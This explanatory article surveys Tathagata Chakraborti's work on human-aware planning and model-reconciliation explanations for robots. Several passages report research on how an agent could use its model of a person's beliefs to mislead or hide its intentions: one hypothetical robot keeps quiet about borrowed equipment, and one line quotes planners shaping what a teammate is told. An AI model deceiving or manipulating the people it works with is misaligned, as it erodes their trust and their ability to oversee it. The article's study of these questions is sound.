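# Tathagata Chakraborti on explicable planning and when AI agents may lie

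## Chakraborti's career and his picture of a robot working with people

Tathagata Chakraborti is a computer scientist at IBM Research who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Much of his research concerns machines that plan while a person watches or works on the same task. The person's model of the task may differ from the machine's, and Chakraborti studies what the machine should do and say when it does.

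The work is relevant to honesty because a machine needs a model of what its listener believes to explain itself well, and it can use the same model to mislead. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati require every explanation to agree with the planner's own model. They point out that without this requirement, a planner could give explanations that are false according to that model. Chakraborti and his doctoral adviser, Subbarao Kambhampati, later studied how such an agent could lie and whether people would accept it.

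### Career

Chakraborti had already written papers on robot arms and brain-signal control when he entered the doctoral program in computer science at Arizona State University in 2013. He joined Kambhampati's Yochan Lab, named after the Sanskrit word for "plan". In 2016 he won an IBM PhD Fellowship. According to ASU News' *Improving robot-human collaboration with the help of IBM*, the fellowship included a $20,000 stipend, an internship and a mentor at IBM, Kartik Talamadupula, a former member of the same lab. Chakraborti said at the time that he would not be surprised if he ended up at IBM.

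The dblp bibliography page *Tathagata Chakraborti* dates his thesis, *Foundations of Human-Aware Planning: A Tale of Three Models*, to 2018. The latest evidence that he works at IBM Research is the affiliation listed in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025), a paper on language models that he wrote with Kate, Rizk and four others. It appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in March 2026.

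### What a planner computes

Classical planning, the oldest and simplest form of planning, describes the world as a list of facts. The facts that hold at a given moment make up the state. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it adds to the state and the facts it deletes. Each action also has a cost. A planning model consists of the facts, the actions, a starting state and a goal.

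Suppose a robot in a hallway has to reach a storeroom. Rubble blocks the door between them, but there is a longer route through a side passage.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the door | Robot in hallway, door clear | Robot in storeroom, no longer in hallway | 1 |
| Clear the rubble | Robot in hallway, rubble at door | Door clear, rubble gone | 5 |
| Take the side passage | Robot in hallway | Robot in storeroom, no longer in hallway | 4 |

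The robot can reach the goal by clearing the rubble and going through the door, for a total of 6, or by taking the side passage, for a total of 4. Taking the side passage is the optimal plan, meaning the one that reaches the goal with the lowest total. If the door had been clear at the start, the optimal plan would have been to walk through it, for a total of 1.

Chakraborti and colleagues write a model M as a triple ⟨D, I, G⟩, where D is the domain (the possible facts and the actions), I is the initial state and G is the goal. The cost of a plan π in a model, C(π, M), is the sum of the costs of its actions if the plan reaches the goal, and infinity if it does not. For example, "go through the door" has a cost of 1 in a model where the door is clear and infinity in a model where rubble blocks it. Almost all of Chakraborti's later work on explanation relies on the fact that a plan's cost depends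 on the model.

Chakraborti's usual setting for a robot with a human observer is an urban search-and-rescue operation. The robot goes into a damaged building where it would be dangerous to send people, while a human commander directs the operation from outside. The commander's map predates the damage, which brought down walls, closed some routes and opened others. The commander gives the robot high-level tasks and leaves it to work out the route.

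In the storeroom example, the door is clear on the commander's map, so the sensible plan has a cost of 1, but the commander watches the robot take a route with a cost of 4. The robot is working properly, and the commander's reasoning is sound given the map.

Chakraborti and colleagues chose this setting partly for convenience. The two pictures differ only in their starting state, although the algorithms would treat a lost ability or a changed goal in the same way. People with no training can also read a floor plan and spot a blocked door, which makes it easier to find volunteers for experiments. The researchers suggest that logistics problems, by contrast, would need expert judges.

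### The three models

The first model, M^R, is the robot's own. A planner that uses only this model does classical planning, and in the example it sends the robot down the side passage regardless of who is watching.

The second is the person's own model, M^H, which covers what the person can do, believes and wants. The robot has no direct access to it and works from an estimate, M^H_r. Most of Chakraborti's early doctoral work does not go beyond this estimate. In *Planning with Humans in the Loop*, a 2015 abstract of his doctoral research, a commander and a robot share a building and a limited supply of medical kits. They are not a team and have made no commitments to each other. The robot predicts the commander's likely goals, uses them to calculate the probability that each kit will be in use at each moment, and searches for a plan whose use of the kits overlaps as little as possible with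 the commander's likely use.

A year later, *Planning for Symbiotic Action* (Chakraborti, 2016) described three kinds of behavior that this method produces. The robot may accept a worse plan to stay out of the person's way. It may find a better plan than its original one because the person is about to change the world in a way that helps the robot. If some communication is possible, it may negotiate with the person over when each of them gets the kit.

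The robot can also use its estimate of the person's model to give help that nobody has asked for, which Chakraborti calls planning for serendipity. It looks for part of the person's predicted plan that the two could replace with a joint plan requiring less effort. To avoid obstructing the person, who doesn't know help is coming and so can't plan around it, the robot must leave everything the person does before the intervention unchanged and ensure that the world afterwards is in the state the person was aiming for.

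At the end of the 2015 abstract, Chakraborti acknowledged that his robots had beliefs about people but that he had not accounted for people's beliefs about the robots. He asked how a robot could act as a person expects, "so as not to unpleasantly surprise him".

The third model, M^R_h, fills that gap. It is the person's mental model of the robot, or what the commander takes the robot's situation, abilities and goal to be. In the example, it is the old map with the robot placed on it. A planner with this model can compute how its plan will look to the person. If the plan looks wrong, the planner has two honest options. It can switch to an explicable plan, one close to what the person expects, or it can explain the plan by correcting the person's model. It can also exploit the model to hide its intentions.

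Chakraborti and colleagues define a human-aware planning problem as the triple ⟨M^R, M^H_r, M^R_h⟩. A solution is a joint plan that may include actions by the robot and the person and must achieve the goals of both. Earlier work on "human-aware" planning, including that of Rachid Alami's group, mostly adapted the robot's part of a joint plan to the person's part. Chakraborti and colleagues added the person's view of the robot.

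The robot also has only an approximation of M^R_h, and the authors use one symbol for both the real model and the approximation because the robot has only the approximation to work with. The notation is reasonable, but it hides a risk. If the commander finds a plan odd because of an outdated map, the robot can correct the error if it has estimated that map correctly, but otherwise it may correct a mistake the commander never made. The authors propose that when an explanation fails to satisfy the person, the robot should conclude that its estimate was wrong and ask for more information.

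They can also represent doubt about the estimate from the start. An annotated model lists some conditions as certain and others as possible, and gives each possible condition a probability. With k possible conditions there are 2^k candidate models, so ten give 1,024. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 that the commander's map shows the left door clear, and 0.5 that it shows the right-hand passage clear. There are then four candidate maps, and the one with both routes open has a likelihood of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

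### From three models to six

In practice, the three-model papers often used fewer than three models. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017), Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati left the person's own model empty, which makes the person an observer who takes no part in the plan. They did this to focus on the mental model, and said the simplification did not affect the relevance of their results.

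Five years later, two of those authors thought the framework too narrow. In *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022) objected that it captured only settings in which a passive observer tries to make sense of a machine's decisions. Their extension, which Chakraborti did not co-author, keeps each side's models of itself and of the other and adds each side's beliefs about the task as a whole, making six models in total. Neither side knows the true task underlying these models.

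The additions matter because the robot can be wrong. With a separate model of the true task, a person can correct, teach or debug the machine, and Zahedi and colleagues sort a large body of research by which party's information changes which model. The criticism fits the explanation papers better than the original definition, which allowed for joint plans. But Chakraborti's scheme judges the person's errors against the robot's model, which may itself be mistaken, and this caveat applies to the later sections.

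### Why teamwork is a cognitive problem

Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues make the case for all this modeling in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017). They argue that working in a team is "mostly a cognitive rather than physical coordination activity". Good human teammates recognize how the task and their colleagues are doing, anticipate what will happen next, and act on it without being asked. The authors think people will expect the same of a robot, and that the team will suffer if they do not get it. A robot has to infer its teammates' goals, knowledge and workload because it cannot sense them directly.

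They illustrate the point with an invented rescue. A heavy object blocks a hallway, and the robot moves it after consulting its model of what its human partner can lift. The partner finds a victim and needs a medical kit but does not know where one is. The robot has a kit but no time to deliver it, so it leaves the kit in the hallway where it predicts the partner will walk and lets the partner know. Later it borrows equipment from a second team and does not tell its partner, who already has too much to attend to.

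The lifting and carrying here are ordinary, and their value comes from being done at the right moment for the right person. The scenario is an illustration, not an experiment, and it assumes considerable physical skill. In another part of it, for example, a robot catches a board before it falls on someone. Chakraborti and colleagues also concede that nobody knows how far findings about human teams apply to teams with robots. The argument is strongest as a criticism of the standard agent design, which represents the state of the world but leaves out what a colleague is thinking.

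Their redesign adds the person's beliefs, workload and trust to the state, and the effects of an action include how it changes these. The robot plans speech for its results, as it does any other action. They write openly that the planner must consider how to "affect/manipulate" the person's mental state. In the mild case of the borrowed equipment, the robot keeps quiet out of consideration, but it still decides what its partner hears.

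They consider obtaining the mental model perhaps the hardest part of the program. The robot can learn something about what people do by watching them, but it can learn what they think of it only through continued interaction.

In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018), Chakraborti and Kambhampati want AI that works in symbiosis with people, making up for human limits instead of replacing humans. They divide the research into representing a person's mental state, learning that representation and using it. They add that a machine that models a person's mind leaves that person open to manipulation. This can happen without malice or a misunderstood goal, because a machine that shares the team's aim but has more information may best serve that aim by misleading a teammate.

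### Work at IBM

In Chakraborti's work at IBM, the person working with the AI is more often a designer or an office worker than a rescue commander. D3WA+ (2020), his paper with Sreedharan, Muise and others, is part of a line of work on declarative dialogue agents, in which a designer specifies what the agent can do and what it must achieve, and a planner generates the conversation's structure. The paper applies explainable planning to the designer's task of building the model.

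D3BA, from the same year, optimizes business processes with non-deterministic planning, in which an action can have more than one outcome, such as a form being approved or rejected, and the plan must cover each. A third paper from 2020, *From Robotic Process Automation to Intelligent Process Automation*, describes the trend from software that repeats scripted office tasks to software that uses more AI.

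Two papers at the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence continue the planning work. One demonstrates interactive plan selection, in which a user chooses among plans with the help of ordinary-language instructions, temporal logic (a formal notation for requirements such as "never do this before that"), and landmarks (here, sets of actions from which every valid plan must use at least one). In the other, Turgay Caglar, Chakraborti and colleagues ask whether large language models can repair faulty planning models. Many edits can make a faulty model technically work, and the paper's subtitle, *Towards More Likely Models for AI Planning*, refers to the harder problem of finding a plausible one.

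The 2025 paper is entirely about language models. Software agents built on them call outside tools, such as a hotel-booking service, and get back long blocks of structured data. Kate and colleagues wrote 1,298 questions about real responses from such tools and put them to 15 models. GPT-4o, which is now well behind the frontier, was the most accurate at 77 percent. When questions required filtering or combining entries, every model did better by writing a short program to find the answer than by reading the data and answering directly. For simple look-ups, 10 of the 15 did better by answering directly.

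Chakraborti's recent publications are more often about language-model agents and the tools they use, but he still works on robots and human-aware planning. dblp lists a 2025 paper with Maximilian Diehl and Karinne Ramirez-Amaro on robots that identify the missing steps in a task so that a person can demonstrate them, and a 2024 journal article on mental models with his old Arizona State collaborators.

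## Explaining a plan by correcting what the listener believes

Long before Chakraborti began his doctorate, planners could explain their plans, usually by showing how a plan followed from the planner's own model. For instance, a planner might point out that one action supplies a condition a later action needs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a "soliloquy". It helps a programmer who is debugging the planner and already knows the model, but it does little for the rescue commander with the outdated map. If the robot shows that the side passage costs 4, the commander can agree and still ask why it didn't use the door, which costs 1 on the old map.

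The commander is missing a fact about the door. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a correction to the listener's model that lets the listener see that the plan is good. They call this model reconciliation.

### The formal problem

A model reconciliation problem consists of a plan π*, the robot's model M^R and the person's mental model M^R_h. The plan is optimal in M^R but may not be in M^R_h. An explanation is a set of changes that turns M^R_h into an updated model M′. It is complete if

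C(π*, M′) = C*(M′),

where C*(M′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in M′. In other words, once the person accepts the corrections, they can find no better plan than the robot's.

In the storeroom example, removing "door clear" from the commander's model is enough, because it makes the door route impossible and leaves the side passage, at 4, as the optimal way in. Adding "rubble at door" would not be enough. A real commander would infer from the rubble that the door was not clear, but the formal model includes only the facts listed in it. It would then contain both the rubble and a clear door, and the door route, at 1, would still be optimal.

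Completeness is a strong demand because it requires comparing the plan with every alternative. If the commander asks about just one alternative, called a foil, the robot's plan only has to work in the updated model and cost less than the foil.

### The Fetch robot

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the idea with Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple. A person directing it may not know this.

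| Action | Robot's model | Person's mental model |
|---|---|---|
| Move | Needs arm tucked and torso lowered | Needs neither |
| Tuck | Tucks arm and lowers torso | Only tucks arm |
| Crouch | Lowers torso | Lowers torso |

To carry a block to another location, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck, move and put it down. The person expects the same plan without the tuck. If every action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 and the expected plan costs 3.

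The two models differ in three places, but the person only needs to learn one of the differences, that moving requires a tucked arm. The person then agrees that the tuck is necessary and can find no better plan. This correction is the minimally complete explanation (MCE), the smallest set of true corrections that makes the plan optimal in the person's mental model.

The explanation stops working if the person later learns another true fact, that moving also requires a lowered torso. They still don't know that tucking lowers the torso, so in their model the robot's plan fails, and a working plan would need both a tuck and a crouch.

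To prevent this, the robot can give a minimally monotonic explanation (MME), the smallest set of true corrections that keeps the plan optimal whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. In the example, an MME has two corrections: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. The robot's plan then stays optimal even if the person also learns about the arm. This MME does not contain the MCE, although an MCE is never longer than an MME. A problem can have several MMEs, and in this example the original correction about the arm plus "tucking lowers the torso" is another.

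A person who has heard only the two facts in the paper's MME will think that crouching prepares the robot to move just as well as tucking its arm does. The two options have equal cost, which is enough to satisfy the definition, so the explanation justifies this plan. But it doesn't teach the person how to operate the robot, and if they later direct it, they may leave its arm out.

### Four requirements and four kinds of explanation

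Chakraborti and his colleagues want explanations to meet four requirements. Completeness is the condition above. Conciseness means few corrections, on the assumption that a longer explanation is harder to take in. Monotonicity means that no later fact from the robot's model can undo the explanation. Computability concerns how easily the planner can find the explanation. Meeting one requirement can make another harder to meet, and the four main kinds of explanation meet different combinations of them.

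| Explanation | Corrections included | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | All differences in the actions the plan uses | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model patch | All differences | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MCE | Fewest that make the plan optimal | Yes | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| MME | Fewest that keep it optimal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |

The authors assigned these ratings themselves, and "concise" overstates how brief the plan patch is, since it includes all three differences in the Fetch example. The patch can also miss the difference that matters if it concerns an action the person expected but the robot did not take.

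Whether a minimally complete explanation (MCE) is good enough depends on how long the conversation will last. Chakraborti and his coauthors compare giving an MCE to teaching Newtonian physics at school and relativity at college, or to a doctor telling a patient less than they would tell a colleague. But if a robot explains many plans to the same person, a later MCE may undermine an earlier one.

### Searching through models

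To find these explanations, the planner searches through possible models of the task. It represents each model as a set of short statements, such as "move has precondition arm tucked" or "the starting state includes door clear". Each edit adds or removes one statement. The planner may add a statement only if the robot's model contains it, and may remove one only if the robot's model lacks it. Every edit therefore brings the mental model closer to the robot's, which keeps the explanations true to the robot's model.

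The search for an MCE goes as follows:

1. Start from the person's mental model, with no edits.
2. Take a candidate model with the fewest edits so far and compute the cost of its optimal plan.
3. If the robot's plan has the same cost, stop. The edits made so far are the MCE.
4. Otherwise, create a new candidate for each permitted edit and go back to step 2.

To save time, the planner first tries edits that affect actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the person.

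The search for an MME starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences between the two models that the robot can leave unmentioned, with the plan staying optimal whichever of them the person later discovers. The remaining differences form the MME. If leaving out one set means the plan may not stay optimal, the same is true of any larger set that contains it, so the planner can skip those. With ten differences there are 1,024 possible models, but on four test problems the search examined only 32 to 128.

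### How short the explanations are, and how long they take to find

The researchers tested the algorithms on three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Rover (planetary exploration) and Logistics (moving packages). They created faulty mental models by deleting preconditions and effects at random, and tried four problems in each domain.

| Domain | Differences | MCE size | MME size | MCE search (seconds) | MME search (seconds) |
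|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 2–3 | 3–5 | 12–127 | 305–1,101 |
| Rover | 10 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 13–105 | 2,018–3,801 |
| Logistics | 5 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 71–100 | 9–14 |

In BlocksWorld and Rover, one to three corrections out of a possible ten were enough. In Logistics, nearly every difference mattered, so the robot had to mention almost all of them. Explanations can be short only when most of the person's errors don't affect the plan.

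Search time is the bigger problem, because the planner has to find an optimal plan for each candidate model. In a separate BlocksWorld test, the search for one MCE took 18 seconds with three differences, 109 with five, 600 with seven and 6,850 (almost two hours) with ten. On another problem, the time rose only from 2 to 48 seconds.

Chakraborti and his colleagues also tried a shortcut that replaces the optimality check with simpler tests, such as whether every action in the plan contributes to a later one. It saved little time in BlocksWorld and Rover. In two Logistics problems it took about a third of the time but returned three corrections where the minimum was five, so those explanations were incomplete.

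*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) later showed that the decision version of the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP in a standard ranking of problems by difficulty. Better algorithms can still help in particular cases. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou and colleagues (2021) restated the problem in logic, and their method outperformed a state-of-the-art solver on planning problems.

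### Do people explain this way?

The 2017 paper had no human participants. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies in the search-and-rescue setting for a second paper with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*.

In the first study, students played the robot. Each saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's faulty map, and had to mark changes on the teammate's map to convince them that the plan was correct and optimal. Each participant did this for 12 plans. Twelve participants had no further instructions, and ten also had to use as little information as they could.

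Most participants produced MCEs when asked to be brief, but without that request they mostly marked every difference between the maps, which is a model patch. Chakraborti and colleagues had expected people to leave out irrelevant details unprompted, and they list that hypothesis as failed in the version published in 2019. They suggest it failed because the full list of differences was short and nobody was in a hurry. The MCE therefore resembles what people do when communication is limited more than what they do by default.

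Most participants agreed that map corrections were necessary to explain their plans, but they were less sure that corrections were sufficient. Many added written comments, some of which compared the plan's cost with that of particular alternatives, a comparison that a list of corrections leaves to the listener. Other explanations left out facts that the teammate could infer from watching the plan succeed. For example, if the robot has already driven down a corridor, the teammate doesn't need to be told that the corridor is clear.

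*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) cites these studies as evidence that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans. The evidence that it is natural is weak. The researchers wanted to find out which differences people would choose, so they told participants to annotate maps, and the study therefore can't show that people would have started from model differences on their own.

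### Do the explanations work?

In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game. On each of 12 maps, they saw a plan from the robot and had to decide whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass. Players earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, 5 for an explanation and none for passing. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work, although the game contained no such plans.

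Players who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly" able to give the right answer. Those who received an MCE or a model patch recognized that the plan was optimal. Those who received a plan patch could generally tell whether it proved the plan optimal or only showed that it would work. Most players found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study.

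This is good evidence that people can use such corrections, but it covers only players who chose to ask. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) defend this restriction on the grounds that players who did not ask may have had a different map in mind from the one on the screen. The restriction is reasonable for testing the explanations themselves, but it leaves open how much better the players did than they would have without help.

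The decisions about when to ask fit the theory less well. When the plan was already optimal on the player's map, and so should have needed no explanation, players still asked about a third of the time. When the plan looked suboptimal on their map, they asked only about 60 percent of the time. The second figure is more striking because, under the scoring, a player who expected an explanation to settle the matter should have asked unless they were already about 93 percent sure of the answer. Players also seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other.

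According to the paper, players made unnecessary requests because the game rewarded caution and the best route was hard to find by eye. The paper attributes the missing requests mostly to people's limited ability to draw inferences, and accepts that this is also a limitation of its theory. Some players may instead have trusted their own map too much, and the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

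### When the robot doesn't know what the listener believes

The basic method assumes that the robot has the person's complete mental model, written in the same formal language as its own. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the standard language for planning models). The assumption is more plausible in a rescue, where everyone starts with the same blueprint, but elsewhere the robot has to estimate the person's model.

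Their main answer is a conformant explanation, a single set of corrections that makes the plan optimal in every candidate mental model. To find one, the robot uses the annotated models described earlier to build two versions of the task, rather than checking every candidate. In the easiest version every uncertain condition helps, and in the hardest every uncertain condition gets in the way. A plan that works in the hardest version works in every candidate. If it is also optimal in the easiest version, no candidate has a better plan, because any plan that works in a candidate also works in the easiest version. With 16 candidates this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for checking each separately. The same method can produce one explanation for several people with different beliefs.

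A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues think could annoy them and reduce their trust. The robot can ask questions instead. In one example, it asks whether the commander knows that a path has collapsed. The commander does, so the robot has nothing left to explain. But questions also take the listener's time. In 19 of the 30 test problems, the questions and corrections together outnumbered the corrections in the conformant explanation.

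These extensions allow for doubt about the person's model but still treat the robot's model as correct. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) does the same, assigning probabilities to what the person may believe. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller dialogue would let the person correct the robot.

### When the listener can't work out the plan

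The other large assumption is that the listener plans perfectly. Completeness guarantees that the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model, but someone who can't compute the optimal plan may not realize this. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest accepting a plan within some margin of optimal, or comparing it only with the few plans the person is likely to think of.

*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), sorts explanations by what they describe. Some describe the planning algorithm, for example by displaying its search tree, and mostly help the people who build planners. Others describe the plan itself, for example by summarizing a long one. Most research on explainable planning concerns a third group, which describes the model of the task. Within this group, the survey distinguishes model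 reconciliation from inference reconciliation, which helps a person who has the right model but lacks the planner's computing power.

Real listeners often need both. One later method finds the simplest version of the robot's model that can answer the person's question, then uses that version to explain. For example, if the person asks about an impossible route, the robot can leave out every detail unrelated to why the route fails.

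Sreedharan and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2021 that model reconciliation was the only existing method of explaining plans with three properties that the social sciences associate with good explanations: accounting for what the listener expects, selecting from the available reasons, and contrasting the decision with alternatives. This seems to conflict with the summary table in their 2020 survey, where they credit several inference-reconciliation methods with the same three properties. Their way of selecting reasons is also crude, since it counts every correction equally by default. They report a study in which people preferred some logically equivalent explanations to others, particularly those about the effects of actions.

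### Answering "why not?" with another plan

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, explain plans without a model of the listener. They first showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions, 157 of which were "why" questions. In about 90 percent of the 168, people asked why the plan did one thing instead of another. Most often, they asked why the plan included an action at all (75 questions).

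Their system turns such a question into a constraint, adds it to the planner's model and plans again. In their warehouse example, a user might ask why a robot called Jerry travels from shelf 4 to shelf 5. The planner looks for a plan without that trip, and the user compares it with the original. The user can then keep adding constraints until satisfied.

In the storeroom, the commander would ask why the robot did not go through the door. The planner would return a plan that clears the rubble and then uses the door, for a total of 6 instead of 4. The commander would learn about the rubble, but would have to spot it in the new plan. With model reconciliation, the robot would tell the commander about the rubble directly, provided it had correctly guessed what the commander believed.

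Krarup and colleagues' method requires only a shared vocabulary of actions and objects. The original plan doesn't have to be optimal either, which suits practical planners, since they often produce plans that work but aren't optimal. The user may also end the exchange by deciding that their own plan is better, which the basic version of model reconciliation doesn't allow. But the user must know what to ask, and someone who wrongly believes that a plan is fine will not question it.

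Researchers are now putting language models between the user and this kind of planner. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) reports a study of such a system with 131 participants, many more than in the studies above.

### Recent uses

The 2017 definition is still in use. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, describes explanation as making minimal changes to the human's model to bring it closer to the robot's. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) extends model reconciliation and the MCE to neural networks, which have no list of actions and preconditions. But *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) describes model reconciliation as one candidate and says that a general account of explanation has yet to emerge.

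Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) change the method most, in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*. They work with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments, and argue that users can't be expected to supply a complete mental model. Their system instead infers the relevant belief from the user's question. If someone asks why the robot can't grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to the robot's entry for a green mug. The system then checks, in order, whether the robot has information about that type of object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot has located the mug, and whether an unmet precondition prevents the action. It uses the first mismatch it finds as the explanation.

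This no longer guarantees that the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model, because the questions are about single actions, but it lets the user correct the robot. If the robot says it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the system changes the robot's model. Users can correct only the robot's beliefs about the current scene, because teaching it a new skill or type of object often requires an expert.

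## Doing what people expect, or explaining why not

A robot can avoid some explanations by acting as people expect. An explicable plan is one the robot can carry out and that is optimal, or close to it, in the person's mental model. In symbols, the plan π must reach the goal in M^R, and C(π, M^R_h) must be close to C*(M^R_h), the lowest cost of any plan in the mental model.

### Learning what people expect

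*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea with a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may be its lowest-cost plan, but the person who gave the order may not know that. The paper's planner therefore minimizes the plan's cost plus a weighted penalty for its distance from the plan the person expects.

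The robot can't observe the person's mental model, so the researchers used examples to estimate the distance between the robot's plan and the one the person expects. A person follows a plan one action at a time and labels each action with the task it seems to serve, such as collecting or storing a resource. Some actions get no label, such as a rover driving to a neighboring cell and straight back for no apparent reason. The explicability score is the share of actions with a label, so a ten-action plan with two unlabeled actions scores 0.8. A statistical model trained on these labels predicts the scores of new plans. In a paper that dblp dates to 2016, Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues used people's feedback to learn the distance between a plan and the expected one.

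Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues later criticized both methods in *Explicability?* (2018), a taxonomy of this research, although several of them had worked on those methods. Someone who can assign a task to every action may still not have expected the plan. People asked to label what they expect may also report what they would prefer. The light-bulb example has the same ambiguity, since most people would object to broken bulbs even if they expected them.

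Acting as expected can make the robot less efficient, because it gives up its own best plan for one that fits someone else's model. Chakraborti and colleagues also noted in their study of explanations that the expected plan may be impossible. In the storeroom example, rubble blocks the door the commander expects the robot to use. The side passage looks too inefficient on the commander's map, and the map shows no rubble to clear. No plan the robot can carry out will make sense to the commander unless the robot also corrects the map.

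### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

In 2019, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, presented a planner that chooses a plan and an explanation at the same time. The robot must be able to carry out the plan, and the plan must be optimal in the mental model once the person has accepted the corrections. Among the combinations that meet both conditions, the planner picks the one with the lowest value of

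|E| + α × (C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R)).

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the term in brackets is the plan's cost minus the cost of the robot's optimal plan. The constant α sets how many corrections the robot would make to save one unit of plan cost.

When α is 0, the robot ignores cost and chooses whichever plan needs the fewest corrections. When α is at least the total number of differences between the two models, the robot follows its optimal plan. No explanation can be longer than the full list of differences, so if any worse plan costs at least one unit more, explaining the optimal plan is never worse than accepting the extra cost. If several plans tie for the lowest cost, the planner picks the one that is easiest to explain. That explanation can be shorter than the minimally complete explanation (MCE) of a plan chosen in advance.

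In the storeroom, the formula selects the side passage and one correction at every α, because no other plan is more efficient or needs less explaining. Chakraborti and colleagues' own rescue example offers a real choice. The robot has to photograph a location in a damaged building. Rubble blocks the route the commander expects, but the collapse has also opened a new passage.

| Plan | Corrections to the commander's map | Number |
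|---|---|---|
| Clear a different blocked corridor and use it | The expected route is blocked | 1 |
| Take the new passage (the robot's optimal plan) | The expected route is blocked, and two links along the new passage are open | 3 |

If clearing the corridor adds d to the plan's cost, the robot clears it when α is below 2/d and takes the new passage when α is higher. If d is 4, the robot switches at α = 0.5. Even the most explicable plan here needs a correction, which earlier explicable planners could not provide.

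Clearing a corridor to avoid two extra map corrections seems not worth the effort in most circumstances. Chakraborti and colleagues have in mind cases where the robot has a poor connection, such as in a collapsed building or on Mars, or where its commander is too busy to listen. They also suggest that after a software update, a robot could reveal its new abilities a few at a time and otherwise behave as before, to avoid alarming its user.

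### Testing the trade-off

The researchers tested the planner's results with 27 participants in the rescue game described earlier. On six of the 12 maps, players saw the robot's optimal plan. On the others, they saw either an explicable plan, which was optimal on the players' own map and came with no explanation, or a balanced plan with a shorter explanation. The first two columns below show the study's averages. The last three show illustrative values calculated from those averages with the formula.

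| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Total at α = 0.1 | Total at α = 0.3 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |

The explicable plan has the lowest total when α is below about 0.13, the balanced plan from there up to 0.5, and the optimal plan above 0.5. The averages come from different mixes of maps, so these thresholds only show how the formula behaves. The plan costs are more informative, with the explicable plans costing almost three times as much as the optimal ones.

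Players asked for explanations less often when the plan was explicable. They asked about as often for balanced plans as for the robot's optimal plans. The researchers had predicted this because both kinds of plan look suboptimal on the player's map. A balanced plan therefore shortens the explanation but doesn't make the robot's behavior look any more sensible before it is given.

This comparison rests on 54 responses to two maps, including 13 to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones. The unnecessary requests described earlier occurred in about a third of the responses to explicable plans, or only about four of the 13. With so few responses, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between balanced and optimal plans.

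From these requests, Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that the formula should also account for how hard it is for the person to analyze the plan and the explanation. They also suggest that the robot learn a suitable α for each person, since players differed in how cautious they were.

### Making explanation part of the plan

This planner's search through possible mental models is slow, like the search for an MCE, although one search covers every value of α. A faster version, which can miss some balanced solutions, still took between 53 seconds and 93 minutes on test problems with ten differences.

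In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) avoid this search by treating each explanation as an action. Their planner keeps track of the true state, the state the person believes in, and the corrections the person has received. It can use an action only if the robot can perform it and the person believes the robot can. Telling the commander that a path is clear changes the commander's beliefs, which lets the planner send the robot down that path later. The researchers call this a self-explaining plan because some of its actions help the person understand the others.

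A robot's physical actions can also inform the person. The robot can demonstrate a skill instead of describing it, and the planner can account for this when choosing what the robot still needs to say.

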